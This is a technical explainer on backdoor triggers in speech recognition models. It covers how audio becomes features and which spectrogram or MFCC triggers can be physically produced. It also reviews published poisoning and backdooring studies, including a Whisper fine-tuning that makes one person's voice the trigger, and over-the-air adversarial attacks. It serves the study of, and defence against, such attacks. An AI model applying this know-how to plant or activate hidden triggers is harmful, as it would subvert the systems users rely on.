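# Audio backdoor triggers in feature space and in real sound: which ones can be physically produced

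## How sound becomes model input, and where a trigger can be inserted

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers have built backdoors into models that recognise spoken commands, identify speakers and transcribe speech. Anyone who trains a model on other people's recordings, or downloads other people's model weights, risks getting a backdoored one.

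Most audio models take as input a table of numbers computed from a recording. Some researchers insert a backdoor trigger by editing this table directly, while others build the trigger as a sound wave and then compute the table. The success rates reported for the two methods may not measure the same threat, because an edited table may not correspond to any sound that could reach a microphone. This problem hardly arises for images. Image classifiers almost always work on raw pixels, as Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, and a pattern of pixels can be printed on a sticker.

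### From air pressure to a label

Suppose someone says "yes" to a voice-controlled device. The steps below follow *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). The sizes come from *Exploring Filterbank Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2020), which uses Speech Commands, a public collection of 105,829 one-second clips of 35 words.

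The voice makes the air pressure rise and fall, and the microphone turns the pressure into a voltage p(t). A converter then measures the voltage 16,000 times a second:

x(n) = p(n / 16,000)

One second of speech gives 16,000 samples, and the device rounds each to a whole number, typically between −32,768 and 32,767. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so the recording can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz. Many systems also cut high frequencies and drop stretches without speech at this stage, which removes any trigger in those parts before the model runs.

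The software next cuts the samples into short overlapping frames, because speech changes too fast for one measurement to cover a whole word. Each frame is 480 samples long (30 milliseconds) and starts 160 samples after the one before, so neighbours share two thirds of their samples. A window w(n) fades each frame out towards its edges. Frame number t is then

xₜ(n) = w(n) · x(n + 160t)

A Fourier transform breaks the frame into its component frequencies:

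Xₜ(k) = Σₙ xₜ(n) · e^(−2πikn/480)

Repeating this for every frame gives the short-time Fourier transform. Each Xₜ(k) is a complex number, with a size (how strong frequency k is) and a phase (where in its cycle the wave stands). Speech systems usually discard the phase and keep the size, squared:

S(t, k) = |Xₜ(k)|²

This is the spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy at each frequency in each frame. The one-second clip has 16,000 samples but yields 98 frames of 241 frequencies, or 23,618 entries. The entries therefore cannot all vary independently, and most tables of this size are not consistent spectrograms, meaning that no waveform produces them.

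Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. To imitate it, the software pools the 241 frequencies into 40 bands, spaced evenly on the mel scale, m(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700), and takes the logarithm. With Bⱼ(k) for the weight of frequency k in band j:

L(t, j) = log Σₖ Bⱼ(k) · S(t, k)

Some models read these log mel energies directly. Others read MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), which a cosine transform computes from the 40 energies of each frame, numbered 0 to 39:

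C(t, i) = Σⱼ L(t, j) · cos(π · i · (j + ½) / 40)

The first few coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and the rest of the vocal tract. Later coefficients hold finer detail, such as the pitch of the voice, and most systems discard them. The textbook chapter keeps 12 per frame, plus an energy value and rates of change; *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) keeps 20. Keeping 12 reduces the clip to 1,176 numbers, and many different waveforms produce the same 1,176.

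Finally a classifier f, nowadays a neural network, gives every possible label y a score, and the device acts on the highest:

label = the y with the largest f(C, y)

Larger speech models replace the later steps with a neural encoder. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that in Whisper (OpenAI's transcription model), wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, convolutional layers take either the raw samples or the mel energies and pass their output to transformer layers. The result is a learned embedding, a sequence of vectors E = g(x), where training has set the parameters of g. HuBERT, for example, is trained on recordings with parts hidden, and it predicts which cluster of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to.

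The effect a trigger can have also depends on how the system uses the encoder's output. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and the language model receives only the text, so a trigger in the sound can act only on the recogniser. In an end-to-end audio-language model, the language model receives the embedding directly, including information about speaker identity and tone of voice.

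The feature map F is the whole computation from the waveform x to the model's numerical input, whether its steps are fixed, learned, or both.

### A backdoor in a ten-word recogniser

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to recognise ten words from Speech Commands. They first raised the sampling rate of the clips so that the files could hold a tone too high for people to hear. They then mixed this tone into at most 80 of the training clips, 0.59% of the training data, and changed the label of each of these poisoned samples to "off", the target label. They trained the networks as usual. Training lowers a network's error on every clip, and the easy way to lower it on the poisoned samples is to learn that the tone means "off", whatever the speaker says.

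The backdoor barely changed accuracy on clean inputs when the task had ten words. The larger of the two convolutional networks recognised 95.71% of ordinary test clips after training on clean data, and 95.85% on average when 80 training clips carried the trigger. An owner who tested it only on ordinary speech would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. With 30 words, the same network's accuracy fell from 95.14% to 93.52%, with a wide spread between runs, so the backdoor is not always this well hidden.

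The attack success rate measures the other half:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that give the attacker's output / all triggered inputs

Papers often shorten attack success rate to ASR, which is also the usual abbreviation for automatic speech recognition, so Koffas and colleagues use "ASRT" instead. The rate depends on which clips are counted, so the denominator is worth checking in any paper. Koffas and colleagues count their entire test set, including clips where the speaker actually says "off". If the ten words are about equally common, a network with no backdoor would score near 10% just by classifying those clips correctly.

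A more basic limit is that the rate counts only inputs to which the experimenters have already added the trigger. A rate of 99% does not measure whether an attacker could have added it.

### Three places to put the trigger

In *Creating Audio Trigger Poison Samples with ART*, a tutorial for a security toolbox, the code inserts the trigger into the audio file: it mixes a recorded cough into the samples of a quarter of the clips and relabels them "stop" before computing spectrograms. Computing the spectrograms first and then pasting a bright patch onto each would create a feature-space trigger with almost the same code. Someone who coughed, or played the cough from a phone, while another person spoke would introduce the trigger as sound in the room.

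With T for the operation that applies the trigger, the model receives something different in each case:

- features: T(F(x))
- audio file: F(T(x))
- room: F(h ∗ T(x) + n)

The last expression adapts one from *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The term h is the room impulse response (the pattern of echoes between source and microphone), n is background noise, and ∗ is convolution, which here means adding up delayed and weakened copies of the sound. An attack on the audio file, which the model receives digitally, is called over-the-line, and an attack in the room is called over-the-air.

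In each of these attacks, the attacker plants the backdoor during training and activates it later, when the model is in use. These two stages require different kinds of access.

| Where the trigger enters | What the attacker must control in training | What the attacker must control in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | The stored feature tables and their labels, or the training code | The victim's software between the feature map and the classifier |
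| Audio file | Some recordings and their labels, or the training itself | The file or digital stream that goes into the model |
| Room | The same as for an audio file, with clips close to what the microphone will pick up | A sound within range of the microphone; no access to the device |

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies audio backdoors by how much of the training the attacker controls. Some attackers can only add poisoned samples to a dataset, while others run the training or choose the architecture. The first kind of attack is plausible because many speech datasets are recorded by volunteers and open to anyone. But volunteers upload recordings, and the victim's own software computes the features from them. To poison the features directly, an attacker would need deeper access to the victim's systems, or the victim would have to download precomputed features. A third route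 is to publish a trained model that already contains the backdoor. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) assume an attacker who downloads a public speech encoder, plants a backdoor in it and uploads it again for others to build on.

The insertion points differ most in the access an attacker needs once the model is in use. Writing a trigger into the features requires running code inside the victim's system, and an attacker who controls the feature computation may not need a backdoor. Inserting the trigger into an audio file requires much less access when anyone can upload a file, as with a transcription service. It is harder on a smart speaker, where the recording goes from microphone to model without anyone handling it. Yun and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot alter the recording and can only play a sound in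 the room, where it mixes with the user's speech.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper so that one person's ordinary voice is the trigger. The model produced the attacker's text on 90.2% of new clips of that person and on 1.7% of clips of other people. The attacker needs no access once the model is in use, because the victim supplies the trigger by talking. This attack is an exception to a description by the US standards agency NIST (2025), fair when it was written, of backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

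The trigger can also be inserted at different points in the two stages. Koffas and colleagues poisoned audio files and then played their tone from a laptop to a phone. Chen and colleagues digitally added a room's echo to training files and activated the backdoor with sound in the real room. When the insertion points differ, the network may learn the trigger as it is in the file, while the microphone picks it up altered by h and n. Chen and colleagues blame this mismatch for the failure of many digital triggers over the air.

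### Four grades of producibility

A trigger defined as a change to the features falls into one of four grades, according to how close it comes to being a real sound.

The least physically producible triggers require features that no waveform has, so no recording y the attacker makes can satisfy F(y) = T(F(x)). A likely example is a trigger that sets one spectrogram entry to its maximum and everything around it to silence, because the next frame contains most of the same samples and would also contain some of that energy. An attacker can use such a trigger only by modifying the features directly.

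A trigger is producible by editing if some waveform has the triggered features, but making that waveform requires changing the recording itself. For example, an attacker can raise the pitch of a recorded voice and upload the resulting audio file, but can't raise the pitch of someone else's voice by playing sound from a loudspeaker in the room.

Producible by addition means that one fixed sound d, mixed with any speech, yields the triggered features closely enough for the backdoor to fire:

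F(x + d) ≈ T(F(x)) for practically every x

The attacker no longer has to know what the victim will say, but can't expect an exact match. Mixing sounds adds their waveforms, not their spectrograms, and the logarithm makes the same d change the features of quiet speech more than those of loud speech.

The top grade is a trigger that works over the air, meaning it fires the backdoor after travelling as sound through a room into a microphone. The model then receives something like F(h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ d + n), where h₁ and h₂ are the separate echoes for the person speaking and the loudspeaker. The loudspeaker must be able to produce the sound and the microphone to record it. An attacker also can't start playback at the exact sample where the trigger sat in training, so Yun and colleagues require their triggers to work at any offset. Abdullah and colleagues, writing about altered inputs to ordinary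 models rather than backdoors, likewise rate an attack that works over the air as much stronger than one that needs a file. The losses on the way to the microphone are the same for both kinds of attack.

Each grade is stricter than the one before. Editing requires only that a suitable waveform exists. Addition requires, in effect, that the same extra sound produce a suitable waveform for every utterance. Over the air, that sound must also survive equipment, echo and noise that the attacker does not control. Researchers can largely settle the first three grades on a computer, using the feature map, but the fourth requires a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, or at least a good simulation of them.

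A room's echo doesn't fit this order well. It naturally reaches the microphone over the air, so it can receive the top grade, but it can't be produced by adding a fixed sound to the speech because it reshapes the speech.

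## Which spectrograms belong to a real sound

A network can be backdoored by training it to react to an edit of some spectrogram entries. Let F be the feature map, which turns a waveform into a spectrogram, and let T be the edit. The trigger can be produced by editing a recording x if some waveform y satisfies F(y) = T(F(x)). It can be produced by adding a sound if one fixed sound d satisfies F(x + d) ≈ T(F(x)) for practically every recording x.

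These conditions are similar because an attacker who has found a suitable y for a recording x can set d = y − x. Every edit of a file therefore amounts to adding some sound to it, but that sound depends on x. For example, doubling the volume of a recording multiplies every entry of its spectrogram by four and requires d = x, so a loudspeaker would have to play the victim's words at the moment the victim spoke them.

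### The same problem in malicious software

A similar gap between features and real objects exists in attacks on malware detectors. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call the set of real objects (programs, images, sounds) the problem space and the set of their numerical descriptions the feature space. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature vector that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. In a problem-space attack, the attacker has to change the object itself, and the classifier computes the features from the changed object.

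The feature change an attacker wants rarely matches exactly the change that results from modifying a real object. To give an Android app one harmless-looking feature, the attacker may have to insert a function call, which needs valid parameters and imported code that alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, written η, so the classifier receives the original features plus δ + η, where δ is the intended change. They also point out that adding the same piece to two different objects can produce different η.

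Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when a real attack exists. A working feature-space attack is necessary, because if no permitted change to the features fools the classifier, no change to the object will. It is also sufficient if, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker knows a transformation of the object that produces exactly that change. They were studying inputs altered to fool ordinary classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to backdoors. A high attack success rate with an edited spectrogram shows that the network can learn the trigger, which satisfies only the necessary condition.

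A real attack also has to use only the available transformations, keep the object's meaning, seem plausible to a person and survive preprocessing such as noise filters. The limit on transformations is the strictest for an attacker with a loudspeaker, who can only add sound.

Pierazzi and colleagues treat audio, like images, as an easier case than software. It is easier in one respect, because the steps from waveform to spectrogram are differentiable, so an attacker can calculate which small changes to the samples would move the spectrogram in a desired direction. But their second theorem suits images because an attacker can set every pixel independently, which is not possible with the entries of a spectrogram.

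### Shared samples and leaking frequencies

Another common setup uses frames of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), still starting 160 samples apart. Neighbouring frames share 240 samples, and every sample away from the ends of the clip belongs to two or three frames. The software appends 112 zeros to each frame to fit a 512-point Fourier transform.

No waveform has a spectrogram in which one frame is loud and the frames on either side are completely silent, so a trigger with this pattern can't be a real sound. The preceding frame contains the first 240 of the loud frame's 400 samples, and the following frame contains the last 240, so together they cover all 400. If both are silent, every sample in the loud frame is zero, and the loud frame is silent too.

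An attacker could partly confine a sound to one frame by placing a single click at the frame's exact centre. The click also falls near the edges of the two neighbouring frames, where the window has almost faded out, so it reaches them at about a tenth of its amplitude. But a click contains all frequencies equally, so it produces a bright column spanning the spectrogram's full frequency range. The attacker also doesn't control where the frames begin when the sound is played over the air.

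Frequencies depend on each other in a similar way. The Hann window, a common choice for fading out the edges of a frame, is

w(n) = ½ − ½ cos(2πn/N)

where N is the length of the frame. Multiplying a tone by the constant ½ leaves it at its own frequency. Multiplying it by the cosine produces two weaker tones, one frequency bin above and one below, with a weight of ¼ each. So even a perfectly steady tone, centred on one bin, puts half as much amplitude into each neighbouring bin as into its own. In energy, the neighbours get a quarter.

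Those figures assume that the Fourier transform is as long as the window. The appended zeros place the bins closer together, so the leakage spreads over more of them. The nearest neighbours have about 66% of the central amplitude and the next ones about 14%. A zero-padded frame also cannot have energy in only one bin, because inverting such a frame would give a steady tone across all 512 points, and the last 112 have to be zero.

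*Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction* (Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama, 2008) derived the general conditions that a table of complex numbers has to meet to be the short-time Fourier transform of a real signal. A simple practical check is to convert the table into a waveform and transform the waveform again. The table passes if the result is the same table, and *DiffPhase* (2022) uses this as the definition of consistency. The check needs both the size and the phase of every entry. A spectrogram holds only the sizes, so it belongs to a real sound if some choice of phases would pass.

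A figure in *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* shows what happens to spectrograms that don't belong to a real sound. Speech and music spectrograms with randomly deleted entries become smoother along both time and frequency when they are converted to a waveform and back. A trigger made of broad patches should therefore lose mainly its sharp edges, while one made of isolated pixels should lose much of its pattern.

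### Counting the entries

As in the earlier example, one second of sound yields more entries than it has samples. Here it has 98 frames of 257 frequencies:

98 × 257 = 25,186 magnitudes

Only 15,920 of the 16,000 samples contribute, because the last 80 are too few to fill another frame.

Each magnitude changes smoothly with the samples, apart from a kink at zero. The spectrograms of all possible waveforms therefore form a surface with at most 15,920 dimensions inside a space of 25,186 dimensions. This surface has no volume, just as a line has no area, so a table filled with random numbers has probability zero of being a consistent spectrogram.

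The count does not rule out any particular edit. Multiplying the whole table by four gives another consistent spectrogram, and so does shifting it by one frame, which delays the sound by 160 samples. The count also does not show how far an edited table is from the nearest consistent one. A line has no area, but it can wind so tightly across a sheet of paper that it passes within a millimetre of every point. Consistent spectrograms could likewise lie close to every edited table, and the difference might well be too small to affect a network's output.

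A spectrogram may not match any real sound even if it has fewer numbers than the audio has samples. Pooling the frequencies into 40 mel bands leaves 3,920 numbers per second, far fewer than the samples, but neighbouring frames share samples and so still constrain one another.

### Searching for the missing sound

To find out how close an edited spectrogram comes to a real one, researchers can try to build the sound. The standard method dates from 1984 and takes its name from Griffin and Lim. It starts with the target magnitudes A, which are the square roots of the spectrogram's entries, and proceeds as follows:

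1. Give every entry a phase, either at random or copied from the original recording.
2. Convert the columns back into frames and overlap them to form one waveform. Where frames disagree about a shared sample, the conversion compromises between them.
3. Compute the short-time Fourier transform of this waveform. Its magnitudes will usually differ from A.
4. Keep the new phases, put the target magnitudes A back in and return to step 2.

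The search stops when the waveform hardly changes from one round to the next.

The missing phase can be recovered because the magnitudes contain information about it. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains that adjacent frames share part of the signal and that leakage spreads energy across nearby frequencies. With enough overlap between frames, the magnitudes determine a real waveform completely except for its sign, since flipping the waveform upside down leaves them unchanged. The same redundancy means that most tables of magnitudes don't correspond to any real sound.

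Perraudin, Balazs and Søndergaard (2013), in *A Fast Griffin-Lim Algorithm*, describe the method as jumping back and forth between two sets of tables. One contains every table that comes from a waveform, and the other contains every table with the target magnitudes. If the sets have a table in common, the target is consistent. If they don't, the search can at best settle where the two sets come close. The relative error of a candidate waveform y is

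E(y) = ‖ |STFT(y)| − A ‖ / ‖A‖

where STFT is the short-time Fourier transform and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squares. For a consistent target, some y brings E to zero. For an inconsistent one, every waveform leaves a residual.

A low E is good evidence that a matching sound exists, because the search has produced one. A high E is weaker evidence that none exists, because the search can get stuck. Perraudin and colleagues tried the search on spectrograms of real recordings, where an exact answer was known to exist. After 10,000 rounds, even their faster version perfectly reconstructed only one signal, a very short one of 400 samples. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (Sun and Smith, 2012) reformulated the problem to avoid getting stuck and got better reconstructions than Griffin-Lim. Perraudin and colleagues considered such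 methods too slow, at the time, for signals longer than 128 samples.

Poor sound quality is ambiguous for the same reason. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) attributes the extra reverberation in Griffin-Lim speech to badly chosen starting phases. But according to *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018), the algorithm may never produce good audio from an artificially created spectrogram, no matter how many iterations it runs. A sensible control is to run the same search on the unedited spectrogram. If the residual is almost as large as it was for the edited one, the algorithm is probably the cause.

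When a trigger is small, a low residual E can mean that the search has rebuilt the speech but lost the trigger. For example, if the edit changes the table by 1%, measured in the same way as E, the untouched recording already has an E of 0.01. Dividing E by the size of the edit gives a more informative measure. A value near zero means that the trigger survived, and a value near one means that the result is no closer to the target than the original recording was.

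Even this ratio doesn't predict how the model will react, because the network may respond to a blurred version of the trigger or may depend on the lost detail. The direct test is to convert the edited spectrograms to audio, compute the features again and remeasure the attack success rate.

### Adding a sound to speech

Even a trigger with a perfectly consistent spectrogram does not simply add that spectrogram to the one of the speech. Let X be the complex number for one frequency in one frame of the speech, and D the corresponding number for the trigger. The combined energy is

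|X + D|² = |X|² + |D|² + 2|X||D| cos θ

where θ is the phase difference between them. If both have size 1, the sum has size 2 when they are in step, 0 when they are exactly opposed, and anything in between otherwise.

Tiny changes in timing can move the result across this whole range. At 1,000 Hz, half a cycle lasts half a millisecond, and sound travels about 17 centimetres in that time. Moving the loudspeaker that much further from the microphone can change the result from a doubling to silence. An attacker whose trigger has to work at any offset, as Yun and colleagues require, can't rely on any particular θ.

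This problem also arises when separating a mixed recording into its sources. *Spectrogram Inversion for Audio Source Separation via Consistency, Mixing, and Magnitude Constraints* (2023) describes a search for sources that have consistent spectrograms, have magnitudes close to given targets and add up to the recorded mixture. The last requirement has to be stated separately because sources with the right magnitudes may not add up to the mixture.

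The phase matters much less when one of the sounds is far louder. If D is ten times the size of X, their sum is between 9 and 11 times the size of X, which is within one decibel of D alone. If the trigger is loud enough, the spectrogram of the mixture is therefore nearly the trigger's own, whatever the speaker says. Yun and colleagues rule out triggers that drown the speech, but a trigger could still be loud at frequencies where speech has little energy, like the very high tone that Koffas and colleagues mixed into their training clips.

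Adding sound to speech can roughly produce a bright patch on a spectrogram if the patch is broad enough to survive smoothing and much louder than the speech underneath it. This doesn't work for a dark patch, such as a trigger in which the spectrogram drops to zero between 2,000 and 3,000 Hz for half a second.

This is easy to do in a file. An editor can set the complex numbers in the rectangle to zero and convert the table back to a waveform. Overlapping frames and leakage fill in the edges a little, but the middle stays nearly silent. Any audio program can do much the same with a filter.

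Over the air, the attacker can't remove anything from the speech and has to cancel it, so that X + D = 0 throughout the rectangle. The loudspeaker's sound must reach the microphone as an inverted copy of that part of the speech. One fixed sound can't do this for two utterances that differ in the rectangle, because X₁ + D = 0 and X₂ + D = 0 together imply X₁ = X₂.

Even an attacker who knew the words in advance would need very precise timing to cancel the speech. Reducing it to a tenth of its amplitude requires a phase error below about 6 degrees, even with a perfectly matched volume. At 1,000 Hz that is 16 microseconds, or about 5 millimetres in the distance to the microphone, and the tolerance is smaller at higher frequencies. If the phase is unknown, adding a sound raises the energy on average, because the cosine term averages to zero.

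If the software rescales each spectrogram to its loudest entry, adding a loud sound outside the rectangle would partly get around this. It would darken the rectangle in the rescaled table, but also the rest of the speech.

### Edited spectrograms turned into audio

How much these constraints weaken an attack has to be measured by experiment. The most direct experiments concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors in a network that has no backdoor.

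Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, built consistency into their attack on networks that sort recordings of Latin music into ten categories. After every change to the spectrogram, their program converted the spectrogram to a waveform using the original recording's phases, then computed a new spectrogram from that waveform. The next change started from this corrected spectrogram.

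In one test they put almost no limit on the size of the changes and tried to make every answer wrong. A fully connected network's accuracy, averaged over the categories, fell from 63% to 3%. The changes had on average about a six-thousandth of the music's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 37.8 decibels). The accuracy of a convolutional network, which scans the spectrogram for local patterns, fell from 63% to 21%, but this took far larger changes, with about a ninth of the music's energy. Across their experiments, the changes were audible but minor. Consistency did not protect these networks from an attacker who took it into account.

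Designers of many feature-space triggers instead edit the spectrogram first and may never consider the sound. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) worked in a similar order in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They trained one network on spectrograms of music from ten genres and another on the waveforms. They attacked the spectrogram network without any consistency constraint, converted the edited spectrograms to audio and fed the audio to the waveform network.

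| Attack on the spectrogram | Spectrogram network, edited table | Waveform network, rebuilt audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.64% correct | 78.29% correct |
| One large step | 16.76% correct | 27.91% correct |
| Many small steps | 9.89% correct | 33.35% correct |

Converting unedited music to a spectrogram and back did not lower the waveform network's score, which was 77.99% on the original recordings. The attacks still lowered the score substantially after conversion. However, the attack that was stronger against the spectrogram network was weaker against the waveform network, so a stronger attack in feature space was not necessarily stronger in sound.

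The experiment has gaps that matter for backdoors. Koerich and colleagues did not compute new spectrograms from the rebuilt audio and return them to the first network, which would have shown how much of the attack is lost when the spectrogram must belong to a real sound. The waveform network had different inputs and a different architecture. Part of its drop in performance may also come from added noise in general, which they did not check by testing ordinary noise of the same strength. On average, the four people who compared original and altered clips noticed a difference in every pair, usually a faint background noise.

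Koerich and colleagues also made the conversion easier by saving the phases of the original music and reusing them, which an attacker who edits an existing file can do too. For mel spectrograms they had to estimate the phases with Griffin-Lim, and the audio was so noisy, even without any attack, that they left it out of the test. There is therefore no audio result to compare with the 12.09% accuracy they report for the spectrogram network under the strongest attack on mel spectrograms.

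That noisy round trip can serve as a defence. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) converts incoming audio to a mel spectrogram and back, then compares the transcripts before and after. The transcript of ordinary speech stays roughly the same, but that of adversarial audio often changes because the round trip destroys the fine detail that the attack depends on. The method remained effective against attackers who knew about it and tried to adapt.

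Newer work replaces Griffin-Lim with a neural vocoder, a network trained to produce natural-sounding audio from features. This solves the sound quality problem but makes it easier to overestimate an attack. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that rates speech quality, points out that a vocoder trained on clean speech might turn even a heavily edited mel spectrogram into clean speech, removing the edit. Natural-sounding audio is therefore not evidence that a spectrogram trigger has survived.

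Including the vocoder in the search prevents this. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes a learned embedding of the speech, then uses a vocoder to turn the result into a waveform. A copy of Whisper transcribes the waveform, and the program adjusts the changes according to Whisper's errors. The search therefore favours only changes that still have an effect after conversion to sound.

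Whisper got 75.43% of words wrong on the attacked files, compared with 4.75% on the originals. When Liao and colleagues ran the same process without trying to cause errors, the rate was 6.6%, so rebuilding the speech accounts for few of the errors. Converting the attacked audio to another representation and back, as in *WaveGuard*, lowered the error rate to 57.03%. One of the waveform attacks they compared did almost as well under that defence, at 55.36%, although the attack through the embedding had a much clearer lead against most of the others.

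Liao and colleagues also tested the attack over the air by playing 100 utterances from three people through a loudspeaker in a room and recording them with smartphones. The model got 78.23% of words wrong, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. This is a preliminary test in one indoor setting with the phone facing the loudspeaker, but it shows that a change designed in a feature space can still cause errors after being played aloud and recorded.

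Liao and colleagues edited recordings of speech, computing new changes for every utterance, which took about ten seconds each. They then played the full altered speech through a loudspeaker. Nobody was talking in the room, so the experiment does not show that such changes can be produced by adding sound to live speech. The method could work against a system that accepts recorded speech.

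## Turning MFCCs and learned embeddings back into sound

Many models take MFCCs or a learned embedding as input instead of a spectrogram, and someone designing a trigger can edit these just as easily. Whether a real sound can produce the edited features depends largely on how many numbers the representation contains. MFCCs contain far fewer numbers than the recording has samples, so a small edit usually matches many sounds. A learned embedding can contain more numbers than the recording has samples, in which case most edits match no sound exactly, and finding out how close a sound can come requires a search.

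### What the mel bands leave out

The mel step replaces the 257 energies in each frame with 40 weighted sums. The weights are never negative, and most systems use the overlapping triangular filters described in *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016). Each sum measures how much energy a band contains but not where in the band it lies, so sounds that differ in fine detail can have the same mel energies.

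Because the bands overlap, no sound can produce some edits to their energies. Suppose the bands cover 0 to 8,000 Hz and a 512-point Fourier transform places its frequency bins 31.25 Hz apart. The third band peaks near 142 Hz, between the bins at 125 and 156 Hz, and every bin inside it also lies inside the band below or the band above. No sound can produce a trigger that puts energy in this band alone, because the two neighbouring bands together always receive at least a third as much. At the top of the range, the bands are hundreds of hertz wide, and a tone in the middle of one adds almost no energy to the next.

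### What the cosine transform leaves out

The logarithm and the cosine transform lose nothing by themselves, since both are reversible. The loss comes from throwing away most of the 40 coefficients afterwards. According to *Audio Signal Processing Using Time Domain Mel-Frequency Wavelet Coefficient* (2025), MFCC systems keep only 8 to 13. With 13, one second of speech becomes

13 × 98 = 1,274 numbers

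*Speech waveform synthesis from MFCC sequences with generative adversarial networks* (2018) gives a simple way back. Let S be the spectrogram (that paper uses magnitudes instead of energies), M the table of filter weights and D the cosine transform cut to its first rows. Then

C = D log(M S)

Ŝ = M⁺ exp(D⁺ C)

The superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for an inverse when a matrix has discarded information. In words, the inversion works as follows:

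1. Put zeros in place of the discarded coefficients and undo the cosine transform. This gives a smoothed set of log energies.
2. Exponentiate them.
3. Spread each band's energy over its frequencies, and set any negative results to zero.
4. Find phases, for example with Griffin-Lim, and build the waveform.

Sound reconstructed from MFCCs is rough. *MFCCGAN* (2023) notes that simple reconstructions often hiss, and compares keeping even 40 coefficients from 128 mel bands, a relatively large number, to saving a JPEG image at 30% quality.

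An edit may still be possible when the third step produces negative energies. The 257 unknown energies have to satisfy only 40 sums, which leaves many solutions. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares, but another may have no negative values. A fair test would search only among non-negative spectra.

The zeros in the first step are also only one choice for the 27 missing coefficients, and other values give different sounds with the same MFCCs. A second of audio has about twelve samples for each of the 1,274 numbers the model reads. Near a typical recording, adjusting the samples can probably change each of these numbers independently. If so, for every small enough edit to the MFCCs, some sound produces the edited values exactly.

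### What an edited coefficient sounds like

Each coefficient describes a ripple across the whole frequency range. Adding Δ to coefficient i in one frame, for any i except 0, changes the log energy of every band j:

change in L(t, j) = (Δ / 20) · cos(π · i · (j + ½) / 40)

Adding to the logarithm of a band's energy multiplies that energy, so this edit strengthens some bands and weakens others by fixed factors, as an equaliser does. If the trigger makes the same change in every frame, an attacker can produce it almost exactly by filtering the recording.

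The victim's preprocessing may remove such a trigger, though. Many systems subtract each coefficient's average over time, as *Auditory System for a Mobile Robot* (2016) does to remove the effects of filtering. This subtraction also removes any change that is identical in every frame.

Adding a fixed sound can't change the MFCCs of every recording in the same way. If the speech has energy a in some band and the added sound has energy b, the log energy rises on average by about log(1 + b/a). This is 0.69 when the two are equally strong, 0.01 when the speech is a hundred times stronger and 4.6 when it is a hundred times weaker. The cosine transform mixes all 40 bands into every coefficient, so even a single added tone changes all the MFCCs, by amounts that depend on what the victim is saying. A network may still learn to recognise these varying changes, but this has to be tested with real mixtures.

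### Edits of MFCCs that no sound can match

Overlapping frames still limit which triggers can be produced as sound, because even a click at the exact centre of one frame leaves about a hundredth of its energy in each neighbouring frame. Many systems store an energy value for each frame alongside the MFCCs. No sound can produce a trigger that sets one of these values to its maximum while the surrounding frames are silent.

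Loudness also limits which triggers can be produced. The zeroth coefficient is the sum of the 40 log energies, so adding 400 to it multiplies the energy in every band by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the loudest samples of a recording reach half the 16-bit range, an attacker can only quadruple the recording's energy before it clips. Reshaping the wave so that more samples lie near the limit would allow some more energy, but far less than a 22,000-fold increase in the loud parts of speech.

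The strictest limit comes from delta coefficients, which describe how the MFCCs change over time. Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, computes them from the static coefficients c of nearby frames:

first delta = c(t + 2) − c(t − 2)

second delta = [c(t + 3) − c(t − 1)] − [c(t + 1) − c(t − 3)]

Raising one static coefficient by 1 in frame 50 must therefore raise its first delta by 1 in frame 48 and lower it by 1 in frame 52. The second deltas must change in frames 47, 49, 51 and 53. The model receives 39 × 98 = 3,822 numbers per second, but two thirds of them are deltas computed from the static coefficients. A trigger pasted onto this table like a patch on a photograph almost certainly breaks these equations. An attacker can easily avoid this by editing the static coefficients and recomputing the deltas.

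### Early attacks through the MFCCs

Past work on adversarial examples shows how hard the inversion is in practice, because it also required finding a sound with suitable features.

Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, exploited the fact that many sounds share the same MFCCs. They computed MFCCs from spoken commands with deliberately coarse settings and converted them back into audio. The resulting audio contained enough detail for a speech recogniser but was hard for people to understand. All the commands they selected worked on a phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers. Two of the researchers had each listened to about 500 candidates to choose the promising ones, so this result doesn't measure the method's success rate.

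*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra et al., 2016) repeated the attack with background noise. Phones correctly interpreted 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of the normal ones, while people understood 41% of the garbled commands and 81% of the normal ones. Garbling hindered people more than phones, but it did not completely hide the commands from them.

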